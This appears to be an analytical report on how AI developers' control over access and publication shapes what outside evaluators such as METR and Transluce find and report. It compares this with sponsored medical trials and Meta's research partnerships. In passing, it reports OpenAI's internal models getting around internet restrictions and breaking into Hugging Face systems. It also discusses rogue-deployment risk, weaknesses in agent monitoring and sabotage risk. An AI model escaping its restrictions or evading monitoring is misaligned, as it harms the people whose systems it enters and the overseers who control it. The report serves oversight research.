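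The results on attitudes are harder to adjust because the public does not know exactly what most of the 63 changes did or when Meta made them. Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This answers part of the criticism, since they never claimed to have tested every version of the algorithm, but readers could not have learned from it that the version they tested had changed during the study.

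Bagchi and colleagues do not show that Meta made the changes to influence the research, and the election alone would explain them. But they warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better if it knows researchers are studying it. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its feed. An AI developer that updates a model or its safeguards during an evaluation creates the same problem.

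The critics could check the result only because Meta had also shared data with them, though it did not oversee or review their study. Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022, so a similar check on a later study would be harder.

### Research that stopped and conclusions that changed

Companies can stop research by cutting off access. The NYU team suspended investigations, and Twitter's new prices ended or redirected dozens of projects. There is much less evidence that researchers reached milder conclusions because they feared losing access. Edelson and McCoy became more outspoken after Facebook closed their accounts.

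Stopping research can make the evidence more favourable to companies if they mainly stop the projects most likely to embarrass them. Twitter's prices applied to friendly and hostile researchers alike, so they reduced the amount of evidence without obviously biasing it. Selective cut-offs like the one affecting NYU researchers are more worrying, but there are too few known cases to show a pattern.

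Incomplete data can also distort results, even when researchers report their findings candidly. Meta has historically limited research access to public accounts with more than a minimum number of followers, and set a higher minimum for accounts whose data researchers could fully download, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). A study using this data could miss harmful posts that spread through many small accounts.

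*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had at least one author with recent funding, collaboration or employment ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but a reader could have identified these ties in only 20%. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support.

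Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies may have steered attention from their products towards their users, or they may simply have supported people who already studied users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. They also did not test whether papers with ties reached milder conclusions than independent papers on the same question, the comparison that would matter most for AI evaluators.

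### Access programmes for AI researchers

AI developers choose individual researchers as well as organisations such as METR. OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in 2023 as a pool of outside experts. The company selects the members and decides which of them to call on for each project. Members sometimes work only five to ten hours a year. OpenAI warned applicants that projects were often covered by non-disclosure agreements or kept confidential indefinitely.

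OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* offered more freedom. It invited safety researchers to apply to use the company's next models before release. They could design new evaluations or build controlled demonstrations of how a model might cause serious harm. Applications closed on January 10, 2025. The invitation did not specify how long access would last or what participants could publish.

Other programmes give outsiders a narrower task. OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that did not refuse harmful requests. The experts scored how much the models would help a novice, and OpenAI included the exercise in its system cards. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its own worst-case experiments over several weeks. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why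 it had rejected the others.

Anthropic gives selected safety researchers free credits to use its released models, which saves them money but gives them no more access than the public has. It has also paid people to attack safety systems before release. In one programme, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to defeat a prototype safeguard. Two months is longer than most evaluators get with an unreleased model, but Anthropic decided what the participants would test.

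Researchers outside these programmes must use ordinary accounts, and testing a safeguard often means sending requests that the developer's rules forbid. A company's systems may not distinguish a researcher from someone with bad intentions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that some researchers feared suspension or legal action if they tested models or published their findings. Longpre and colleagues considered company-run access programmes an inadequate substitute for independent access, partly because the company chooses who takes part.

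The image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he and the scientist Gary Marcus were showing that its model could reproduce images from well-known films. Southen opened another account, and the two published their findings in January 2024. The ban made their work harder but did not make it less critical. Southen could get around the ban because the model was already public, but an evaluator who loses access to an unreleased model cannot regain it by opening another account.

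Some terms have become clearer since then, notably through contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed legal protection for outside evaluators. But developers still choose who takes part in their own programmes.

### Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone furthest in taking the choice of researchers away from companies. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The route to non-public data opened on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

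A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision, which for Meta, X and several other large companies means the Irish regulator. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
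- show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the platform's measures against those risks
- commit to publishing their results free of charge.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must also propose another way to meet the request, and the coordinator decides whether to accept that proposal. Only the coordinator can end a researcher's vetted status, after an investigation in which the researcher has a chance to respond. A platform that disliked a finding could not lawfully cut off a researcher with this kind of access the way Facebook cut off researchers at NYU.

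Getting public data, such as visible posts and their view counts, is simpler. Researchers who meet some of the same conditions apply directly to the platform, which must give them access without undue delay. The company therefore still makes the first decision on each application. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access and having terms of service that banned eligible researchers from scraping.

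Article 40 would have solved only some of the problems in the Meta election studies. The academics could have applied for network data without relying on Meta's staff to mention that it existed, although they would still have needed to know what to ask for. The law gives researchers a right to data but not to experiment on a platform's users, so the academics would still have needed Meta's permission to change anyone's feed. It also does not entitle anyone to test an AI model before its release.

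## How control over publication changes what readers see

An evaluator can have plenty of time and no fear of losing access, write an honest report, and still leave readers with too favourable a picture if the developer controls publication. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 chances to sabotage a user's work and finds three cases, one of them serious. The developer could make this look better without anyone telling a lie:

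- It could withhold the report, so that readers never learn that anyone ran the test.
- It could class the record of the serious case as confidential. Readers would know that there were three cases but could not judge how bad they were.
- It could ask for milder wording, so that "sabotage" becomes "unexpected behaviour".
- It could hold the report back until months after release, when customers already rely on the model.
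- It could summarise the work in its own system card and write that the model behaved well in 99.7% of runs.

Withholding reports is the hardest form of control to notice, because every published report may be accurate. If evaluators write 100 reports, 30 of them critical, and developers block half of the critical ones, readers see 85 reports, 15 of them critical. They would conclude that evaluators find serious problems about 18% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

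### Publication rights in clinical trials

No known study has measured how often AI developers do any of this. Medicine has much better records. Companies often pay academic doctors to test their drugs, and ethics committees keep each trial's protocol, which sets out the plan and often the terms of publication. Researchers can compare the protocol with the published paper.

*Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 protocols contained other constraints, and only four had none. The sponsor could see the data as they came in for 16 trials, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason.

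Readers of the published papers would have known almost none of this. *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reports that no paper mentioned the sponsor's ownership of the data or its right to approve the manuscript, and only one disclosed that the sponsor could see accumulating data. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (2007), the same team reported that no protocol or paper from these trials explicitly gave the doctors who ran them the job of writing up the results.

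The researchers had turned to Denmark because they could not get access to protocols in the UK. Gornall describes how, after they published, a national drug industry body publicly attacked them and formally accused them of scientific misconduct.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), a larger study, found much the same. It examined 647 protocols with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to disapprove manuscripts or at least review them. The study combined these two rights because many protocols were too vague to show which one applied, so the figure does not show how many companies had a veto.

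The researchers matched 268 agreements to a published paper, and 197 of those papers (74%) did not mention the agreement. In 25 papers, the authors implied that they had been free to publish as they liked, but the protocols for 18 of those papers contained restrictions.

These counts show that sponsors had power over publication, but not whether they used it. Companies in the larger study did not obviously leave more trials unpublished than others did. Full papers appeared for 60% of the trials that companies ran and 60% of those that academics ran with some industry support. But a company could publish the same share of its trials as others and still choose the ones that made its product look good.

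### Sponsorship and favourable conclusions

Hundreds of studies have looked at the separate question of whether sponsored research ends up more favourable. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled results from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

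| Outcome | Industry-sponsored compared with other studies (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favourable on how well the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results favourable on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

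A risk ratio of 1.34 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on harms is too limited to show whether the two groups differ. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for favourable results and low for conclusions.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to wording because it shows that sponsored studies were less likely to have conclusions that matched their results. A busy reader who went straight to the conclusion could get a different impression from one who studied the data.

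Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Someone checking the papers for flaws one at a time would probably not have found the cause.

Part of the gap has innocent explanations. Companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work. They can also choose which treatment the new drug is compared with, and a weak one makes the new drug look better. A simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials can't separate the effects of these choices from any bias in reporting.

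*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided both problems by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that had other funding.

Across all the drugs, those tested in trials involving their own manufacturer looked 49% more effective (0.17 standard deviations on top of 0.35). They were also much more likely to come out as the best drug in the trial. Oostrom confirmed that companies test better drugs and pick weaker comparators, but the gap remained after accounting for those choices.

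Trial design seemed to explain little of the effect. Adjusting for dose, trial length, number of patients and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness left it at 0.16 standard deviations. Unrecorded differences, such as how closely doctors monitored patients, could still matter.

Selective publication appeared to explain much more. Results for sponsored drugs were considerably more likely to be published when the drugs did well. For other drugs, the result made little difference, so journals were evidently willing to print disappointing results.

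Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. If each of them represented four similar trials, the reduction would be about 50%. If the whole sample, published and unpublished, contained only a quarter of all the trials that had been run, the reduction would be about 90%. These estimates are very uncertain because they assume that unseen trials resemble the unpublished ones researchers found.

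This is the best evidence that control over publication can make a body of honest research misleading. It does not isolate the effect of the contract terms that Gøtzsche and Kasenda counted, because a company that runs its own trial can leave the results unpublished without needing a veto. It also concerns psychiatric drugs, where a company may have run several similar trials and can choose which to publish. An AI developer usually has only one or two outside reports on a model, so it has fewer to choose from, but withholding one would remove a larger share of the evidence.

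### What registration and journal rules changed

In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the leading medical journals, began to refuse trials that researchers had not entered in a public register. Researchers had to register new trials before enrolling the first patient. Registration does not force anyone to publish, but it lets outsiders see that a trial exists and ask what happened to it. Oostrom could find results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and could not have calculated that share without the register.

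In the invented example with 100 AI reports, a register would let readers see that 15 were missing. They could then work out that up to 30% of the reports might be critical, even without knowing what the missing ones contained.

Registration probably also made the published evidence less biased. The sponsorship effect fell after 2005, and it was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though the evidence for the latter finding is weaker. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found that unregistered drug trials had a suspicious jump in results at the 5% threshold for statistical significance. But other rules and habits were also changing. A 2007 US law required many trials to report results within a year of finishing. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half complied, and by 2020 the government had never fined anyone.

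Journal editors also advised researchers to avoid agreements that limited their access to data or their freedom to publish, but companies kept making such agreements. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) draws on documents for 42 trials that Danish committees approved in 2012 and 2013. Of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, 29 restricted publication. Sponsors could delay publication in half of the 42 trials, and in 13 the researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments. None of the patient consent documents mentioned these restrictions.

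More recent trials usually share their protocols but not their data. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, looked at 600 highly cited trials. Of the 303 with only industry funding, 92% had made their full protocol available, a higher share than among other trials, but only one had already made its data available. Of the 409 trials with any industry funding, 89% favoured the sponsor's product, but this is weak evidence of bias because doctors are more likely to cite trials of treatments that work.

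### What AI evaluators have agreed to

AI evaluators have been more open about their publication terms than most of those medical researchers. The table compares four sets of terms from 2025 and 2026.

| Assessment | What the developer could remove | Whether it could stop publication | What the evaluator tells readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI had to review and approve the post | It could block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | Review did not change conclusions, takeaways or tone |
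| METR on Anthropic's automated research risks, 2026 | Sensitive information | Yes, Anthropic had a general veto | Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR on four developers, 2026 | Each developer's own non-public information | No, but a developer could leave silently before approving the use of its information | METR notes redactions only if highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment tests, agreed November 2026 | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models | Transluce keeps editorial control | Transluce can say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

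#### OpenAI's review of METR's reports

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 included a note on its independence, similar to the one it later attached to its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. In an online comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted: details and exact language from a checklist of assurances that OpenAI gave it, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

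The checklist matters most, because METR relied on OpenAI's assurances for things it could not test. The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max summarizes these assurances, including one that there was no "direct training pressure" on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Readers cannot see OpenAI's full statement, so they cannot tell whether "direct" leaves room for indirect pressure. METR considers its summary accurate but did not verify the assurances.

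Confidential evidence also supported one of the report's main numbers. METR projected that, at worst, OpenAI's models might manage tasks of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It settled on a more cautious limit of 20 hours and wrote that confidential information from OpenAI helped to justify that limit. Readers can check the projection, but they can't check the confidential evidence that 20 hours was cautious enough.

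Review did not hold this report up for long. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version on November 14 and published on November 19.

#### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has tried a different arrangement, in which it writes a report arguing that a model's risks are low and METR reviews the argument. In the first trial, METR (2025) saw Anthropic's draft both with and without redactions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic released METR's review alongside its own report and left some disagreements unresolved.

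METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, assessed five redactions in Anthropic's report. It considered their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text was material to any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic made four redactions to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought all five were defensible, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The hidden text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

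This is more useful than a company's statement that it has removed something, because METR had read the missing text. But METR did not review whether the other information that Anthropic had given it privately should have been published. Some of that information led METR to soften or drop criticisms. METR passed some of it on to readers, including Anthropic's statement that one set of sabotage tests had methodological problems and probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. Learning this made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained mistakes.

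A second review shows how a developer's summary can differ from its evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote that none believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given answers that pointed to more risk, and Anthropic had asked them to clarify. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

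The remaining answers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "less than 50%" within three months, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as not believing that the model met the threshold. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the model's months in public use, not on the survey.

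METR began reviewing a section of Anthropic's risk report on March 6 and gave Anthropic two versions of its review on April 27, when Anthropic's survey summary was about two months old. The original version criticised that summary. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), assumed that Anthropic would correct it, and so reports no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, apart from a footnote and an appendix that explain the change. METR published both versions and recommended the original. If METR had published only its updated summary, a proper factual correction would have kept readers from seeing the most embarrassing finding.

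#### A report on four developers

In early 2026 METR also assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company and agreed with each on which non-public information it could disclose. It then wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

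METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the limits of this arrangement. Any company could have left without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details, and METR did not flag these removals because it judged the details not important enough to its conclusions.

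The report also contains the most direct evidence so far that an AI evaluator's need for good relations can affect what it publishes. METR stands by its conclusions, but wrote that this need influenced the design of the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good editing, but an evaluator that didn't need good relations might have kept a few of them, and would have had no reason to avoid comparisons that readers would find useful.

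#### Transluce's terms with OpenAI

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published before the work began, sets out the terms of a six-week assessment inside OpenAI. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

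Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Suppose it finds the same kind of deception in a released model and a more capable internal one, but the internal model deceives people five times as often. Its public report could accurately describe the released model's deception, but readers would not learn that the more capable model deceives people more often, which may be what they most need to know. Transluce does not say whether it could publish such results once OpenAI releases the model.

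The committee is a real safeguard because its members could act on a finding that the public never sees. But it belongs to the organisation being assessed, and outsiders could not tell whether it had ignored a warning.

### The case for letting developers review reports

Developers have good reasons to see a report before the public does. A full record of how an evaluator got dangerous biological advice from a model could help someone else do the same, and a description of a company's internal monitoring could help an attacker evade it. Details of training methods are valuable to competitors. METR itself considers it very reasonable for developers to check that evaluators do not accidentally disclose sensitive intellectual property.

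Evaluators can also get better evidence by promising to let a company review their report before publication. Anthropic would have been less likely to show METR the hidden passages of its risk report if METR had been free to publish them. Evaluators have their own confidentiality rules, but even an honest evaluator may not realise that a harmless-looking detail reveals something important.

Developers can also correct mistakes. OpenAI warned METR on November 12, 2025 that a bug might have affected the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was testing, and METR reran its tests. No outsider could have known about the bug. Anthropic's answers about Opus 4.6 resolved some criticisms that METR would otherwise have published.

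None of these benefits requires the power to block a report. In 14 of the 42 Danish trials that Paludan-Müller and colleagues examined, the sponsor could comment but the researchers did not have to follow its advice. METR's report on four developers worked similarly once they had settled what it could disclose. METR wants future reviews to allow redactions but not a general veto. Its experience with Anthropic suggests that a careful developer would lose little under this arrangement, since Anthropic neither redacted nor vetoed any of METR's review of its automated research risks.

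Deciding what a developer may redact is harder. Security risks and trade secrets are fairly narrow categories, but "non-public information" could cover almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company, including that an internal safety test does not work. A developer could have a sincere commercial reason to remove the detail that would worry readers.

### Whether readers can correct for the terms

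Knowing the terms helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it does not tell them what the full report would have contained. A reader who learns that a developer had a veto knows that the developer could have removed bad news. To correct for this, the reader would also need to know how often developers use such powers and against what kinds of findings.

In medicine, Oostrom roughly estimates how much a manufacturer's involvement inflates trial results, so a doctor could discount sponsored trials accordingly. Some evidence suggests that doctors do trust these trials less, though it is unclear whether they discount them by the right amount. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI evaluations. Readers who ignore the publication terms will trust some reports too much, while those who assume the worst will dismiss good work by METR and others whose conclusions no developer changed.

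Statements about the effect of redactions are therefore more useful than the terms alone. If an evaluator has seen the missing material and writes that it does not alter the conclusions, readers can rely on that judgement instead of guessing. The absence of such a statement is also informative if evaluators otherwise always include one. If METR normally writes that no important information is missing and then leaves the sentence out, readers will know that something has gone wrong, even if METR cannot explain what.

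These statements have weaknesses too. The evaluator decides what counts as important, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back may set a high bar for objecting, as METR admits it did. Several small removals can also change a report's tone even if none of them affects its conclusion. A statement is also worth much less if the developer can edit it. Transluce's agreement addresses this by letting Transluce say publicly when restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI refused, and it plans to document its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard, which would make them easier to compare with other evaluators'.

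Announcing an assessment in advance protects against a report never appearing, which no statement in the report itself can do. Registering a clinical trial helps for the same reason. Transluce named its subject and terms before starting, so people will notice if no report follows. Throughout the process, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the automated research section, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR's exercise with four developers lacked this protection, because a company could withdraw without outsiders knowing it had taken part.

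The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the hardest restriction for readers to correct for. They will know that Transluce tested at least one such model and that OpenAI's board committee has the findings, but not whether those findings were reassuring or alarming. They can't infer this from Transluce's silence, because the ban applies either way.

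## What evaluators found when they were let inside

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let a few outside evaluators work inside the companies instead of only testing models through an interface. This is the nearest thing to a test of whether better access changes what evaluators find, though nobody designed it as an experiment.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this kind of work an embedded assessment. Evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who assess the same risks, usually while working in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first in March 2026 and the second that summer with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a longer METR project that followed at Anthropic.

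METR's exercise with four developers belongs in the comparison because METR had more direct access to non-public information than in its earlier evaluations, although the exercise does not count as embedded under this definition.

| Subject | Evaluators | Length | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents | One METR employee | Three weeks, March 2026 | Part of the internal monitoring and security systems | Charnock and colleagues; METR |
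| AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR | February 16 to March 16, 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and non-public information | METR |
| An incident involving OpenAI's internal agents | A small team from METR and Redwood Research | Six days, July and August 2026 | On-site work, but no queries to the model involved | Charnock and colleagues |
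| The pace of Anthropic's research | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | August 12 to October 29, 2026 | About 15 interviews, plus internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use | Bot Mutiny |

### Monitoring, rogue agents and a break-in

Anthropic runs software that monitors its own AI agents for harmful behaviour. In March the METR employee tried to defeat part of this software and related security systems, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is good evidence that access widens the range of problems evaluators can find, because the weaknesses were in Anthropic's systems and not in a model. Someone testing Claude through an interface could have worked for a long time without finding them.

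It is weaker evidence for the claim that outsiders find more than insiders do, because nobody has reported what an Anthropic employee would have found in the same three weeks.

In an exercise with four companies, METR studied whether AI agents could run without permission (a "rogue deployment"). It assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

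An evaluator with only a public model could have studied the means and some of the motive. The opportunity depended on how each company restricted and monitored its agents, which METR could learn only from the companies. Inside access supplied only part of METR's evidence, which also came from public models, system cards and the March exercise.

The investigation at OpenAI shows that evaluators can work inside a company and still lack important evidence. During internal testing, OpenAI's models had got around restrictions on their internet access and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating what the models had done. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data or query the model involved, so they could not put that model in a similar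 situation and see what it did. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

METR's project from August to October took roughly 140 working days of staff time, compared with about 15 for the March exercise. Anthropic supplied free model use, which METR put mostly toward data analysis.

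METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports several estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
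| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR said the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

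The best evidence that access changed a finding comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which had a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought an overall speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

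Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its best guess, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was and how much doubt the company had. An evaluator who saw only the public version could not have known either.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. METR's access let it take a more critical view of the threshold but didn't make it more alarmed about the overall risk.

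Deeper access can make a finding better informed but harder for anyone else to check. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. AP (2026) reported the assessment's headline result, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

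### The September promises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The evaluators' job would include checking that the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access on September 12. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

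"Employee-like" access can mean many things, because access varies between employees, and someone in payroll usually cannot inspect a training run. More usefully, Charnock and colleagues propose comparing evaluators' access with that of staff who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers (people who study how to make models behave as intended). Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to employees. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

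Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting company, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work. That could pay for far more evaluators than nonprofits can employ. But a company that invests so much in a partnership with a developer may have more to lose by falling out with it.

Anthropic had started giving a METR team employee-like access by October 15, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's study of research speed had begun two months earlier, so it does not clearly show what the new arrangement produces. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. It also reports a comment by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

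OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they include giving the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four pilots in November. Mowshowitz quotes much of OpenAI's description of the terms.

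| Evaluator | Team and length | What the evaluator can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems | Substantive talks only with approved employees unless OpenAI is brought in |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts of earlier runs and safety documents | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
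| METR | Two assessments planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; monitoring systems later | The first phase covers only that run |
| Goodfire | Researchers who study models' internal workings | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Problems that arise during this training may be hard to trace in the finished model, so METR could use its access to the run's checkpoints and records to answer questions that it could not answer with ordinary pre-release testing.

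Goodfire's role differs from the others'. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI, although Goodfire will also publish findings. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public would learn less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The terms of OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Before starting, Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The pilots with Apollo and Transluce also have fixed end dates, whereas the dismissed OpenAI researchers discussed below say Altman promised ongoing access.

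In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected more specifically that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

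These limits matter because evaluators often don't know what to ask for. An employee might mention a failed test that isn't in any document Apollo has received, or a Slack discussion might show that staff doubt a safety claim. OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to show outsiders every message, since Slack also contains personal matters and trade secrets, but it could let evaluators search the channels relevant to a particular assessment.

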